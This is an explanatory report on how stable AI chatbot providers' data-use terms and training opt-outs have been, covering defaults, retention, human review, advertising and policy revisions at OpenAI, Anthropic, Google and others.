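# How stable have AI providers' data-use terms and training opt-outs been?

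## What does a training opt-out control?

A training opt-out is a setting or request through which users of an online service refuse to let the company train AI models on what they type, upload or post. Most large chatbot providers offer one, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its output fits a body of example data more closely. Users' conversations are only part of that data. OpenAI lists three sources for the models behind ChatGPT: the public internet, material from partner organisations, and information that its users, human trainers and researchers provide.

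Providers' data-use terms are the terms of service, privacy policies and help pages that set out what they may do with users' data. Consumer terms cover personal accounts, whether free or paid. Commercial terms cover businesses, and developers who use a model through its programming interface (API). In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents governing the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default and typically exclude business customers' data. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window.

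### The path of one message

Suppose a tenant who has fallen behind on rent after an operation asks a chatbot to help write to the landlord. The message travels to the provider's servers, where the model drafts a letter, and the provider stores both in the tenant's account. It also stores other data, which in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) include the user's internet address, device type and general location. The retention period, which is how long a provider keeps data, varies. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Some storage is hard to avoid because the model needs the earlier part of a conversation to continue it.

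Providers also scan messages for misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and other abuse. Anthropic's automated systems flag apparent violations of its usage policy. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven.

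Employees or contractors may read users' chats, a practice called human review that serves both safety and quality. Google gives a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, who judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms, but the user may well have typed a name and address into the chat. King and colleagues cite a press investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely had access to identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

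The training opt-out acts at the next step, when the provider selects material for a training set. If the tenant has refused training, the provider leaves the conversation out, with exceptions such as chats on which the user has sent feedback. If the tenant has not refused, the provider may include the conversation, and filters it. OpenAI commits to removing personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a mix of tools and automated processes that filter or obscure sensitive data. Neither company promises to catch everything. Even without the tenant's name, the conversation would still mention an operation, a debt and a landlord, which might be enough for a neighbour to identify the tenant.

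Providers store conversations and scan them for safety whether or not the user opts out of training. Review and the selection of training data can overlap, because reviewers' corrections can become training material. The timing of an opt-out also matters. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training.

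During training, the developer's software compares the model's predictions with example text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. The tenant's letter changes many parameters by tiny amounts, and other people's conversations change the same ones, so the model has no separate entry for the letter that an engineer could find and erase. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that a later user can sometimes recover a piece of the original text. More often the text leaves only a diffuse influence, and the guide says removing it is not typically possible.

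Deleting a chat affects the stored copy and future training sets. When a Claude user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from the chat history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, and does not select it for later training. The data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. OpenAI also has a 30-day limit, except for content it has already de-identified and separated from the account for model improvement. To remove a deleted chat's effect on a model with certainty, a developer would have to retrain the model without it. Regulators can also order a company to destroy models it built on improperly obtained data, a remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

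### Which documents bind

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to train on a user's material "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give the company general permission to use content to develop and improve its services, then allow users to opt out of training. Both documents are contracts that a person accepts by using the service.

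OpenAI states in its terms that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", so a user who believed the company had broken the policy would have trouble suing for breach of contract on that ground alone. King and colleagues explain that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can still require businesses to give notice of their data practices and follow what they have announced. California also prescribes much of what a privacy policy must contain. Regulators, rather than users, mainly enforce these duties.

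Help pages are often the most informative documents about an opt-out, but they have the least legal force. OpenAI's terms refer users to a help article for instructions on opting out, while another clause limits the whole agreement to the terms themselves and any service-specific terms. Users therefore have a contractual choice, but the page with the practical details is probably outside the contract. A false statement on a help page could still count as deceptive under consumer protection law, but a regulator or court would have to establish that.

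Understanding what a company does with chats requires reading all of these layers. King and colleagues needed six documents for OpenAI alone: the main privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. In nearly every case, they found practices in the subsidiary documents that were missing from the main policy. They had expected the main policy to be complete because California law calls for a "comprehensive description" of a business's information practices.

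Businesses get a separate contract. OpenAI's consists of its *Business Terms*, the policies they incorporate, and an order form that the customer signs. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not apply to content it processes for these customers. Some business customers also arrange zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding. Large customers may be able to negotiate their terms, whereas consumers can only accept or decline the published ones.

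Even a binding promise may be worth little to an individual. OpenAI caps its total liability to a consumer at the greater of $100 or what that person paid for the service at issue in the previous 12 months. It also requires individual arbitration and bars class actions, although a new user has 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Anthropic has a similar cap, but counts payments from the previous six months. Where the law allows such limits, the tenant on a free account could recover at most $100.

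### Changes and defaults

Consumer terms usually include a clause that lets the provider change them and treats continued use as acceptance. Microsoft's *Your Services Agreement made clearer* states that anyone using the company's consumer services on or after September 30, 2026 agrees to the updated terms, and that anyone who objects can stop using the services and close their account before that date. Anthropic also treats continued access as agreement once it has posted new terms or otherwise given notice of them. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, when a change materially harms the user's position. Its other changes take effect when it posts them.

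That arrangement leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, because it initially decides which changes are materially adverse. A person who never opens the email accepts the new terms by asking another question. These clauses govern the contract, so they don't guarantee notice when an employee edits a help page. King and colleagues observe that most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not when they issue or update a subsidiary one.

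The law puts some limit on how providers change their terms. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warns that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. In the central passage, quoted by the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), the agency objects to companies that adopt looser data practices, such as AI training, and tell consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". A change is retroactive when the provider applies a new term to data it collected under an older, narrower one. For example, if a photo site promises in March not to train on its users' pictures, and in June begins training on new uploads, the change is retroactive only if the site also trains on pictures they uploaded before June.

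A user's opt-in can also apply to data already collected. Google uses Gemini audio recordings to improve its services only if the user turns this on, and the permission then covers recordings already in storage. This differs from a company changing the rule on its own, because the user makes the decision.

With a default-off, or opt-in, setting, the provider trains on the data only if the user agrees first. Google's audio setting works this way, and so do OpenAI's business accounts, since the company does not train on what businesses send through its API unless they choose to share it. With a default-on, or opt-out, setting, the provider trains unless the user refuses. In personal ChatGPT accounts, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" starts switched on, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Companies do not always use these terms consistently. OpenAI describes its business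 customers as "opted out" by default, although they have not had to do anything.

The default probably matters more than the existence of the setting. King and colleagues cite behavioural research showing that most people leave defaults alone, particularly when the choice concerns something they cannot see, such as where their data goes. They expect most users to opt out only if the company prompts them clearly or makes it very easy. EFF argues in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training Made by Big Tech* (2026) that users should always be able to refuse training. A system with training on by default can meet that demand and still collect most people's conversations. Whether failing to opt out counts as meaningful consent is a separate question. It is more complicated in the EU and UK, where "legitimate interests" is a legal basis that allows some uses of personal data without consent, subject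 to a balancing test and a right to object.

### What would make the terms stable

Training is one of four uses of data that terms can govern, alongside retention, human review, and advertising or personalisation. Personalisation means using someone's past conversations to tailor later answers to that person. It need not involve training, because the provider can store notes about the user and give them to an unchanged model. OpenAI has separate controls for memory and training, and further controls for advertisements where it shows them. It may personalise advertisements for users of its Free and Go plans. Google also trains on consumer chats by default, but it does not currently use Gemini chats for advertising.

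A single choice sometimes affects training, retention and human review together. When a Gemini user turns off the setting called Keep Activity, Google stops saving new chats to the activity history, training on them and sending them to reviewers for quality purposes. It still holds them for 72 hours, human reviewers may still see them for safety reasons, and some connected apps stop working. In ChatGPT, by contrast, a user can refuse training and still keep the full chat history. At Anthropic, allowing training also lengthens retention, since the company may then keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. A change in a company's terms can therefore restrict one use of chats while expanding another.

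Whether terms have been stable depends partly on how often they change, but a count of official versions can include trivial edits and miss important ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both link their current consumer terms to the previous version, so a reader can compare the two, but the only difference may be a new product name. OpenAI's help pages display a line such as "Updated: 3 days ago", from which a reader can't tell what the page contained a week earlier.

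The direction of changes to data-use terms matters more than their number. A company that revises its terms five times to shorten retention and narrow human review has been less predictable than one that never changes them, but its users have lost nothing. A single switch from training being off by default to on by default is a much larger change. It also matters how far ahead the company warned users, whether it sent an email, showed a pop-up or posted the new terms without an announcement, and whether it asked users to make a choice.

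The last test is whether a change applies to past data, and mistakes here are hard to undo once a model has been trained. Suppose a provider loosens its terms in the spring, trains a model on years of old conversations, and restores the original wording in the autumn after complaints. The old conversations have still shaped the model, and the provider can go on using it.

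## What do the terms say now, and how often have they changed?

King and colleagues collected the policies of six US chatbot companies as they stood in May 2025. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares AI safety practices, and by some estimates they hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy and followed its links to any documents that covered the chatbot. Because some of those documents were too general, the researchers also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies linked from the sign-up pages, the chat window and the settings.

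They then labelled the passages by topic. Most of the labels came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires a business to list the categories of personal information it has collected over the past 12 months, where it got them, why it collects them and who else receives them. The researchers took a few more from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and wrote new ones for practices that neither law describes, such as training on chats. A second team member checked each person's labelling. They did all of this by hand because they worried that a language model would make mistakes.

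The table below gives their findings on five practices. "Not specified" means they found either nothing on the practice in a company's documents or only ambiguous wording.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a training opt-out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
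| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personalises the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Amazon column doesn't support King and colleagues' summary that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The notice they relied on, in Amazon's Nova chatbot, says the company may review and keep users' submissions to improve its services, "including AI models". This allows Amazon to train on chats, but doesn't establish that it does or whether users can refuse. King and colleagues wrote "appear to", but Stanford University (2025), in its news article about the study, dropped the qualification and reported that six leading companies feed user inputs back into their models. A safer summary is that five companies trained on consumer chats by default and Amazon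 reserved the right to do so.

The study's text and table disagree in other places too. In the text, the researchers write that Google and Meta offer no clear way to opt out, and that Amazon accepts users from the age of 13. They also write that all the companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks, but the table has a "No" for three companies in the row on indefinite retention. Both could be right if the table describes ordinary chats and the text describes exceptions. Google's current notice supports the table on opting out, since turning off Keep Activity stops training on new chats.

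Anthropic's column mixes entries from two dates. In May 2025 the company trained only on chats from users who had opted in, so its first entry would have been "No". In August, shortly before the study came out, it announced that it would train on users' chats unless they opted out, and the researchers updated the entry.

The companies differed more in what else they trained on. Google, Meta and Microsoft also used data from their other products. Microsoft listed Bing, MSN and people's interactions with its advertisements, while Meta listed posts, photos and captions but excluded private messages. Microsoft left out the contents of files that users uploaded to its chatbot, Copilot. It was also the only company at the time to describe removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training, though OpenAI and Anthropic now describe similar filtering.

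The rules for teenagers also varied. Google trained on their chats only if they opted in, and Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Meta and OpenAI gave no separate rule, so the researchers inferred that both probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI now lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account.

Much of this detail came from secondary pages, such as Google's notice for Gemini, OpenAI's help articles and a separate Anthropic notice about model training. Companies used those pages to explain how chats contribute to training, whether people read them, and whether they remove identifying details first. King and colleagues question whether this arrangement complies with California law, and argue that anything a company puts in an FAQ should also be in its main policy.

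### How often companies revised their policies

While King and colleagues studied a single moment, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tracked policies over several years in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They began with 19 developers of large language models, the type of model behind chatbots, and kept 11 whose products had spread internationally and whose documents were in English. These 11 came from five countries. The researchers recovered 74 different versions of main privacy policies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and gathered 115 supplementary documents. Collection ended in August 2025.

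The 74 versions come from nine of the 11 companies. For Google and Meta, the researchers used only the AI-specific pages and left out the main policies, which cover each company's whole business. The table shows the five companies with the most versions. The last column is the period divided by the number of revisions.

| Company | Versions | First to last effective date | Average time between versions |
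|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | February 2021 to June 2025 | 2.5 months |
| Anthropic | 13 | February 2023 to May 2025 | 2.3 months |
| Mistral | 12 | September 2023 to May 2025 | 1.8 months |
| xAI | 9 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 2.5 months |
| DeepSeek | 7 | November 2023 to July 2025 | 3.3 months |

Other companies changed their policies much less often. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had five versions in about three and a half years, and AI21 Labs in Israel had two in four years. The intervals are approximate. The archive can miss a version that was online briefly, and OpenAI's total may include revisions of its separate European policy. Even so, keeping up with OpenAI's policy would have meant rereading it about five times a year.

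Tao and colleagues used a program to compare the sentences in each version with those in the previous one. It ignored identical sentences and paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If their similarity score was above 0.5, the program recorded a modification; otherwise, it recorded a deletion. It counted any leftover new sentences as additions. This produced 3,463 edits, roughly 50 per revision. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by topic, agreeing on 92.8% before discussing the rest. The largest share concerned the data that companies collect from users and what they do with it.

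Most of the edits added text, and the policies have become long. The average version had 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average software privacy policy in 2019. By a standard readability formula, the typical 2025 version required close to 16 years of schooling. About 75% of sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81% in 2023. An earlier study found 72% in general software policies from 2021. The comparison figures predate ChatGPT, so some of the extra length may reflect growth in privacy policies generally.

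The count of edits doesn't separate changes that protect users from changes that expose them. xAI replaced "Service" with "Grok", the name of its chatbot, and later changed it back. OpenAI added "only" to a sentence about when it stores personal information, which narrowed what it could do. In its European policy, OpenAI removed "may" from a statement that it may aggregate data, which committed it to the practice, and then put the word back. The program would count all of these as modifications.

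Tao and colleagues' examples are more informative about the direction of the changes. Several of Mistral's changes gave the company more freedom in how it handles data. In December 2023 it replaced the sentence "Mistral AI does not collect private or customer data" with a description of the data it collected. The change coincided with a product launch, so the old sentence may simply have stopped being true. Mistral also changed its wording on filtering personal data from "best practices" to "good practices", and in May 2025 it deleted a statement that it made commercially reasonable efforts to de-identify data before training on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each added wording that allows them to re-identify data if necessary or required by law.

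Other changes gave users more information or control. After Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published additional pages on how it develops its models and how to opt out. Several companies added publicly available web pages to their lists of training sources. This change is hard to classify because they may have been disclosing something they already did.

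### What prompted the changes

Tao and colleagues compared the dates of the revisions with those of 18 product launches and regulatory actions. Revisions tended to coincide with launches and to come some time after regulatory actions. OpenAI revised its policy a month after the Italian block. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok. A 2023 US executive order on AI had little visible effect on American companies' policies, probably because it was mostly addressed to federal agencies.

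The researchers present these as correlations, and the timing is weak evidence on its own. If OpenAI revises its policy every two and a half months, a date picked at random will fall, on average, about five weeks before the next revision, so a one-month gap after the Italian block is about what chance would produce. The content of the revision is much better evidence. OpenAI added its legal basis for processing data, along with notices about training and children's consent, after the Italian authority had accused it of not being transparent about its use of data. xAI's new section likewise set out its legal bases under European law. Some of the links to product launches are weaker. For example, the researchers note that xAI's first archived policy appeared in the same month as its first Grok model, but a company needs a policy when it launches a product.

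They also found differences between countries, mostly in how much companies disclosed. The policies of the three US companies covered an average of 69.0% of the items on the researchers' checklist, compared with 59.8% for the three Chinese companies. The researchers suggest this is because US companies sell in more countries and so have more legal requirements to address. Broader coverage doesn't necessarily mean better protection, because a company can fully disclose that it trains on everything. European law has had the widest influence. Even DeepSeek, which is based in China, identifies its "data controller", a term from the GDPR. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and xAI has a European addendum.

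Some companies have also stopped naming particular laws. OpenAI renamed its section on California privacy rights "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to the California statute with "local law". The company therefore doesn't have to rewrite the section whenever another state passes a privacy law, but readers have to work out which law applies.

### Changes after August 2025

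Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default a month after Tao and colleagues stopped collecting documents. Their count therefore omits what was probably the most important change to any of the nine companies' terms. They also excluded Google's and Meta's main policies, so the count provides little information about either company.

Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms, followed both companies through 2025. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes three changes from that year. In November, Google announced that its AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, could draw on a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat accounts, a change it introduced worldwide. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, extended AI training on profiles and public posts to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, and let users opt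 out. In December, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertisements and content on Facebook and Instagram. It excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, and gave users elsewhere no opt-out.

Naidu concludes that large technology companies are intensifying their collection of data for AI training. All three changes expand what the companies can do with data, but only LinkedIn's is clearly about training. Google's is about access to data, and Meta's is about advertising and personalisation. Naidu gives no count of changes, so the examples can't show how often companies narrowed what they can do with data.

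The regional differences are better documented. When LinkedIn extended AI training to Europeans' data in 2025, nothing changed for US users, because the company was already using their data. The US terms were already as permissive as the ones Europeans were about to receive, so someone who read only the US terms for that year might have called them stable.

Advertising has changed quickly too. Tao and colleagues observed in 2025 that chatbot companies said little about advertising in their policies because they didn't rely on targeted advertisements for revenue, although some were starting to experiment. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. The test covered logged-in adults in the US on the Free and Go plans, and personalisation was on by default.

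Many edits matter much less. In March 2026, the introduction to OpenAI's help page on training described the benefits "when you share your content with us", and gave ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of its services for individuals. By August, that sentence began "When you allow your content to be used to train our models", and the examples were ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. The new wording makes it clearer what the user is agreeing to, but the default stayed the same.

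### Companies that have published no clear rule

The large chatbot companies' terms are fairly detailed by industry standards. The news site Cybernews graded 500 AI companies from 36 countries in its AI Trustworthiness Ranking 2026, which *63% of Free AI Tools Hide User Data Training, Cybernews Finds* (Chen, 2026) dates to August 18. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* reports that 63% of the companies didn't clearly disclose whether they trained on customers' data. Nine percent had published nothing about how long they kept data or when they deleted it, and another 56% addressed this only vaguely.

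The press coverage contains some mistakes. Electronic Specifier and Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* both say that, of the companies that failed the test, 42% never mentioned training on user data and 21% mentioned it vaguely. These figures add up to 63%, the share of companies that failed, so they must be shares of all 500. Chen's headline applies the result to free AI tools, but the ranking also covers business software.

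Cybernews assessed what companies had published, so its figures don't measure how many of them train on customers' data. A company whose policy doesn't mention training may not do any. ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure* adds that two of the ranking's four advisory board members work for the company that owns Cybernews. The sample extends well beyond chatbots, into areas such as music and interior design. Larger companies generally had clearer policies, and Google's Gemini ranked first overall.

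The survey is therefore more useful as a guide to smaller companies than to the makers of the big chatbots. It also points to a problem with measuring stability by comparing versions of a policy, because a company that has never published a rule about training could start training on its customers' data without changing its policy.

### The terms for eight chatbots

The next table gives the latest dated position for each of eight chatbots. The entries for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come from their providers' own pages. Those for Copilot and Meta AI come from King and colleagues, and the last three from Tao and colleagues.

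| Chatbot | Date | Training on personal accounts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | December 2026 | On by default, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude | Late 2025 | On by default, with an opt-out | Deleted chats removed within 30 days; de-identified training data kept for up to 5 years |
| Gemini | 2026 | On by default; turning off Keep Activity stops it for new chats | 18 months unless the user changes it |
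| Copilot | May 2025 | On by default, with an opt-out | Limited |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | On by default, with no clear opt-out | Indefinite |
| Grok | July 2025 | No opt-out in the main privacy policy | Covered in the main policy |
| Mistral | May 2025 | On for free accounts and off for paid ones; opt-out in the main policy | Covered in the main policy |
| DeepSeek | July 2025 | No opt-out in the main privacy policy | Covered in the main policy |

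The last five rows describe the terms as of 2025, and some have probably changed since then because these companies revise their policies often. Microsoft, for instance, updated the general agreement for its consumer services in September 2026.

The entries for Grok and DeepSeek also need careful reading. If the main policy contains no opt-out, the company may offer no way to refuse training, may describe the setting on another page, or may not need an opt-out because it trains only on the chats of users who have agreed. Tao and colleagues found no training opt-out in Anthropic's main policy either, at a time when Anthropic trained only with users' agreement.

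As of early December 2026, OpenAI may train on prompts, answers, images and files from personal ChatGPT accounts, depending on the user's settings. It doesn't train on temporary chats, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting. Codex has an additional setting for training on full coding environments, and changing the main ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it.

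Claude's training opt-out has a safety exception. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses, even if the user hasn't agreed to general training.

OpenAI still doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but its pages differ on which plans this covers. Its December help article lists the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT, while its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page also lists ChatGPT for Teachers. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its work, education, government and API products, according to The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out*.

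Paying for an account doesn't always get a user the business default. Mistral excluded its paying users' data from training, but individual Claude Pro and Max subscribers have to opt out, just as free users do. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is also on by default for personal ChatGPT Plus and Pro accounts, but off for ChatGPT Business.

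## How did the other chatbots' defaults develop?

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI run the consumer chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, respectively. Most of the documented changes at OpenAI and Google left the training default alone and altered the settings around it, such as how users opt out and what they lose by doing so. For long periods at both companies, users who opted out had to give up their saved conversations.

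### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and trained on its users' conversations from the start. Penn (2023), in *You Ask, I Answer*, read out the company's answer at the time to "Will you use my conversations for training?" The answer was "Yes", followed by a warning that OpenAI's trainers might review the conversations. OpenAI now answers the same question that it "may use your content to train our models" and gives two ways to opt out.

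OpenAI had a form for opting out of training before April 2023. The law firm Proskauer recalls in *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training* that it advised organisations worried about confidentiality to use the form. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* says users had no way to opt out when ChatGPT launched, which may be true of the first weeks.

On April 25, 2023, OpenAI announced in a blog post, *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, that users could turn off chat history in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI didn't train on conversations started with history off, but those conversations also didn't appear in the sidebar, so users who wanted to return to one later had to save a copy elsewhere. The company kept these conversations for 30 days, reviewed them only when it needed to check for abuse, and then permanently deleted them. BGR attributes the new control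 partly to pressure from regulators, and Italy's data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT that year.

OpenAI also let users refuse training without losing their chat history. They could file a request labelled "do not train on my content" through its privacy portal, a website separate from ChatGPT. Beebom's *There's a Secret Way to Opt-Out of ChatGPT Model Training!* reports that nothing in ChatGPT's interface led to the portal, although a help page mentioned it. Free and paying users could file a request, and OpenAI processed Beebom's within a minute or two. The confirmation email described the request as "forward looking", so it didn't cover older material that OpenAI had already separated from the account.

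The portal undercuts any technical argument for tying chat history to training. BGR's writer had refused training and kept the history since early November 2023, after searching for the option. For at least the next six months or so, OpenAI was storing chats for people whose data it had agreed not to train on, so it could presumably have offered everyone that choice in the settings menu. Beebom called the arrangement a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people away from a choice they might otherwise make.

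On April 30, 2024, OpenAI separated ChatGPT's controls for chat history and training, which it had combined a year earlier. Free and Plus users could now opt out of training and keep their history, and anyone who had already opted out stayed opted out. OpenAI announced the change only in posts on X. It also renamed the setting from "Chat history & training" to "Improve the model for everyone", which doesn't mention training and makes opting out sound slightly inconsiderate.

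The change removed the main drawback of opting out, but it also ended the automatic deletion that came with the old switch. Users who opt out of training today still have all their chats stored. To get something like the old 30-day limit, they have to delete chats by hand or use Temporary Chat, which OpenAI introduced at about the same time.

### Exceptions to the ChatGPT setting

The default has stayed on since then, but OpenAI now has an exception to the setting for Trusted Access, a group of programmes for more sensitive work. During sessions in one of them, Daybreak, the company may use content from a personal account to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's choice still applies outside those sessions, so people who want to keep such work out of training have to do it without Daybreak.

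ChatGPT's voice mode has its own training control. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in can refuse training, but OpenAI saves that choice only in the browser they used.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had also added two passages to the explanation of training that it dated March 13. One is a warning that OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a reply, even if the user has opted out. The other extends training to conversations with customer support if the user has left training on. The practices may be older than the wording, because companies often update their help pages after a practice has begun.

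The privacy portal still exists, and having two ways to opt out has caused confusion. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) recounts a dispute that September, in which the developer Edoardo Contente argued that the design made it look as if using only one option might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and described the two as independent ways to opt out. OpenAI's documentation supports him, although some users reported that week that their switch had turned back on by itself.

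Contente was wrong about ChatGPT conversations, but his suspicion that the portal and the ChatGPT switch might differ was plausible. In March 2026, a portal request also covered Sora, OpenAI's video product, but the switch didn't.

### Advertising on the cheaper plans

The largest recent change to ChatGPT's consumer terms concerns advertising. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on January 16, announced that the company would start testing ads in the US within weeks on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell users' data to them, and always to offer a way to avoid ads. The test began on February 9.

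The January post described ads that matched the user's current conversation, though it also mentioned personalisation that users could turn off. By launch, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company was also using past chats and earlier interactions with ads to choose what to show. If several advertisers fit, the one most relevant to the chat appears first. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views or clicks. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. In March it announced plans to expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August 11 it had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

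Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages or by paying for Plus or Pro. Turning off personalisation is a separate choice, and OpenAI doesn't limit messages for it.

OpenAI then revised its privacy policy more than once. Search Engine Land described the March version as allowing ads to be personalised using signals that stay within ChatGPT. A later version allows advertisers to send OpenAI data about people's purchases, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. PPC Land sees some tension with the January promises. The promise not to sell data still holds, because this data moves from advertisers to OpenAI. But a user who read in March that ad signals stayed inside ChatGPT would probably not have expected advertisers to send OpenAI their shopping records.

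OpenAI has also begun using data to advertise itself. askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a repost of a WIRED report, describes marketing settings that were already on for free users. They let OpenAI use data on how people interact with its services to promote ChatGPT elsewhere. The settings don't cover chats, and a spokesperson told WIRED that the policy against sharing conversations with advertisers hadn't changed.

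### Gemini

Google tied saving chats to training on them for much longer than OpenAI did. In March 2025, a single setting, Gemini Apps Activity, controlled both and was on by default for adults. Users had to turn it off to keep future chats out of training and human review, and Google then kept those chats for only 72 hours. Google's notice also allowed it to use consumers' data to improve products it sells to businesses, such as Google Cloud.

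In August 2025, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that the setting would be renamed "Keep Activity", which refers to storage but not training. The setting stayed off for users who had already turned it off. Google also introduced Temporary Chats, which it doesn't train on, and a feature that personalises answers using past chats. The personalisation was on by default.

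In the same post, Google announced that it would use "a sample of your future uploads" to improve its services when Keep Activity was on. The March notice already allowed this, because it listed files and images among the data Google could use to improve its technology. Google may still have expanded its use of uploads in practice, a change that a reader comparing only the two notices would have missed.

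Google's policy on audio moved in the opposite direction. Under the March notice, Google could use recordings from Gemini Live, the spoken version of the chatbot, for improvement. In August, it gave audio, video and shared screens their own setting, which was off by default. Google also told users by email, and the text is available in a blog repost, *Important updates in Gemini Apps* (2025).

That email also narrowed a privacy promise, in a paragraph that began "As before". In March, Google had promised to disconnect conversations from a user's account before reviewers saw them. In the email, Google promised to disconnect them before sending them to service providers, which leaves room for its own staff to review chats that are still linked to an account. Google still used the narrower promise in October 2026. By then it had also added a sentence to its March 2025 notice explaining that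 Gemini's settings don't control the use of chats to create anonymised data for improving Google's services.

Gemini users who refused training by turning off Keep Activity lost their chat history, and Google also disabled their connections to Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify, among others. Phone, messaging and basic utilities still worked. By October 2026, Gemini also needed Keep Activity on to carry out tasks in a remote browser. Users could choose Temporary Chats for individual conversations without changing the main setting, but those chats didn't stay in the history either.

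Users noticed that competitors had stopped tying chat history to training. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* concluded that opting out was an ordinary privacy setting in ChatGPT but a tradeoff in Gemini. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a premium subscriber asked Google to separate history from training and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already had. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no distinction between free and paid plans in Google's help pages on November 8.

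Google announced the separation nine days later. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that users worldwide would be able to keep their history and refuse training once the update arrived over the following weeks. But for people who keep their history off, Google would now save chats for around two months instead of 72 hours.

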